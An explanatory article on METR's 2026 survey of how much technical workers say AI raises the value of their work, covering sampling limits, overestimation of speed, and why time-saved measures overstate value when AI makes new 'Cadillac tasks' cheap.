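METR ran one of the more careful surveys of how much technical workers gain from AI, rather than how much they use it. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 of them, including 87 software engineers, how much AI had increased the value of their work. It asked this in three ways, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times for value, and the median for speed was 3 times.

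The sample is far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's own networks. METR's staff, who know about the perception gap, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR was able to review public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

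The early-2025 trial gives a rough idea of how large the error could be. Developers there believed they were working 1.25 times as fast as without AI, but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey's respondents made the same error, their reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times would really be about 0.9 to 1.3 times. There is no particular reason to think the error has stayed the same, but an error of that size would remove most of the reported gain.

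Even people who judge time perfectly can overstate AI's benefit in surveys, because AI changes which tasks they do. Suppose someone uses an agent to build a chart in half an hour. Building it by hand would have taken ten hours, and they would never have done that because the chart is worth only as much to them as one hour of their ordinary work. They can truthfully report that AI saved them nine and a half hours, although they gained only half an hour's worth of work.

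A few such jobs can distort the estimate for a whole week. Suppose this person works 40 hours. AI doesn't speed up their ordinary work at all, but they now spend four hours a week on eight jobs like the chart:

| | Hours spent | Hours it would take by hand | Value, in hours of ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Eight extra jobs | 4 | 80 | 8 |
| Whole week | 40 | 116 | 44 |

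If asked how long the week's work would have taken without AI, the developer would correctly answer 116 hours, which is 2.9 times as long as it took with AI. But the work is worth only 1.1 times as much as a week's work before AI.

METR (2026) calls jobs that people do only because AI has made them cheap "Cadillac tasks". It distinguishes the uplift on old tasks (what people did before AI), the uplift on new tasks (what they do now) and the uplift in value. If people choose their tasks well, then

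uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In the example, these are 1.0, 1.1 and 2.9. Old tasks give too low a figure because they leave out the benefit of switching to work that AI has sped up. New tasks give too high a figure because they count the full time each task would have taken without AI, even for tasks that nobody would have spent that long on.

The gap grows as AI gets faster. In METR's example, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, and AI speeds up only the pull requests. METR measures the value of the day's work as √(documents × pull requests), so a day that produces only one of the two has no value.

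| Speed-up on pull requests | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 5 times | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

For the same reason, METR treats the time savings it estimated from its staff's Claude Code sessions as a soft upper bound on their real gain. Anthropic's staff poll avoids the problem only if respondents really kept to projects they would have worked on anyway.

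*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. Real people choose partly by how much time they think AI saves, and METR acknowledges that mistaken beliefs could reverse the order of the three measures. If the person with the eight extra jobs overrates them, and each is really worth only 15 minutes of ordinary work, the week's work is worth 38 hours instead of 40, so AI has made that person less productive. The work would still have taken 116 hours by hand, so they could honestly report working almost three times as fast.
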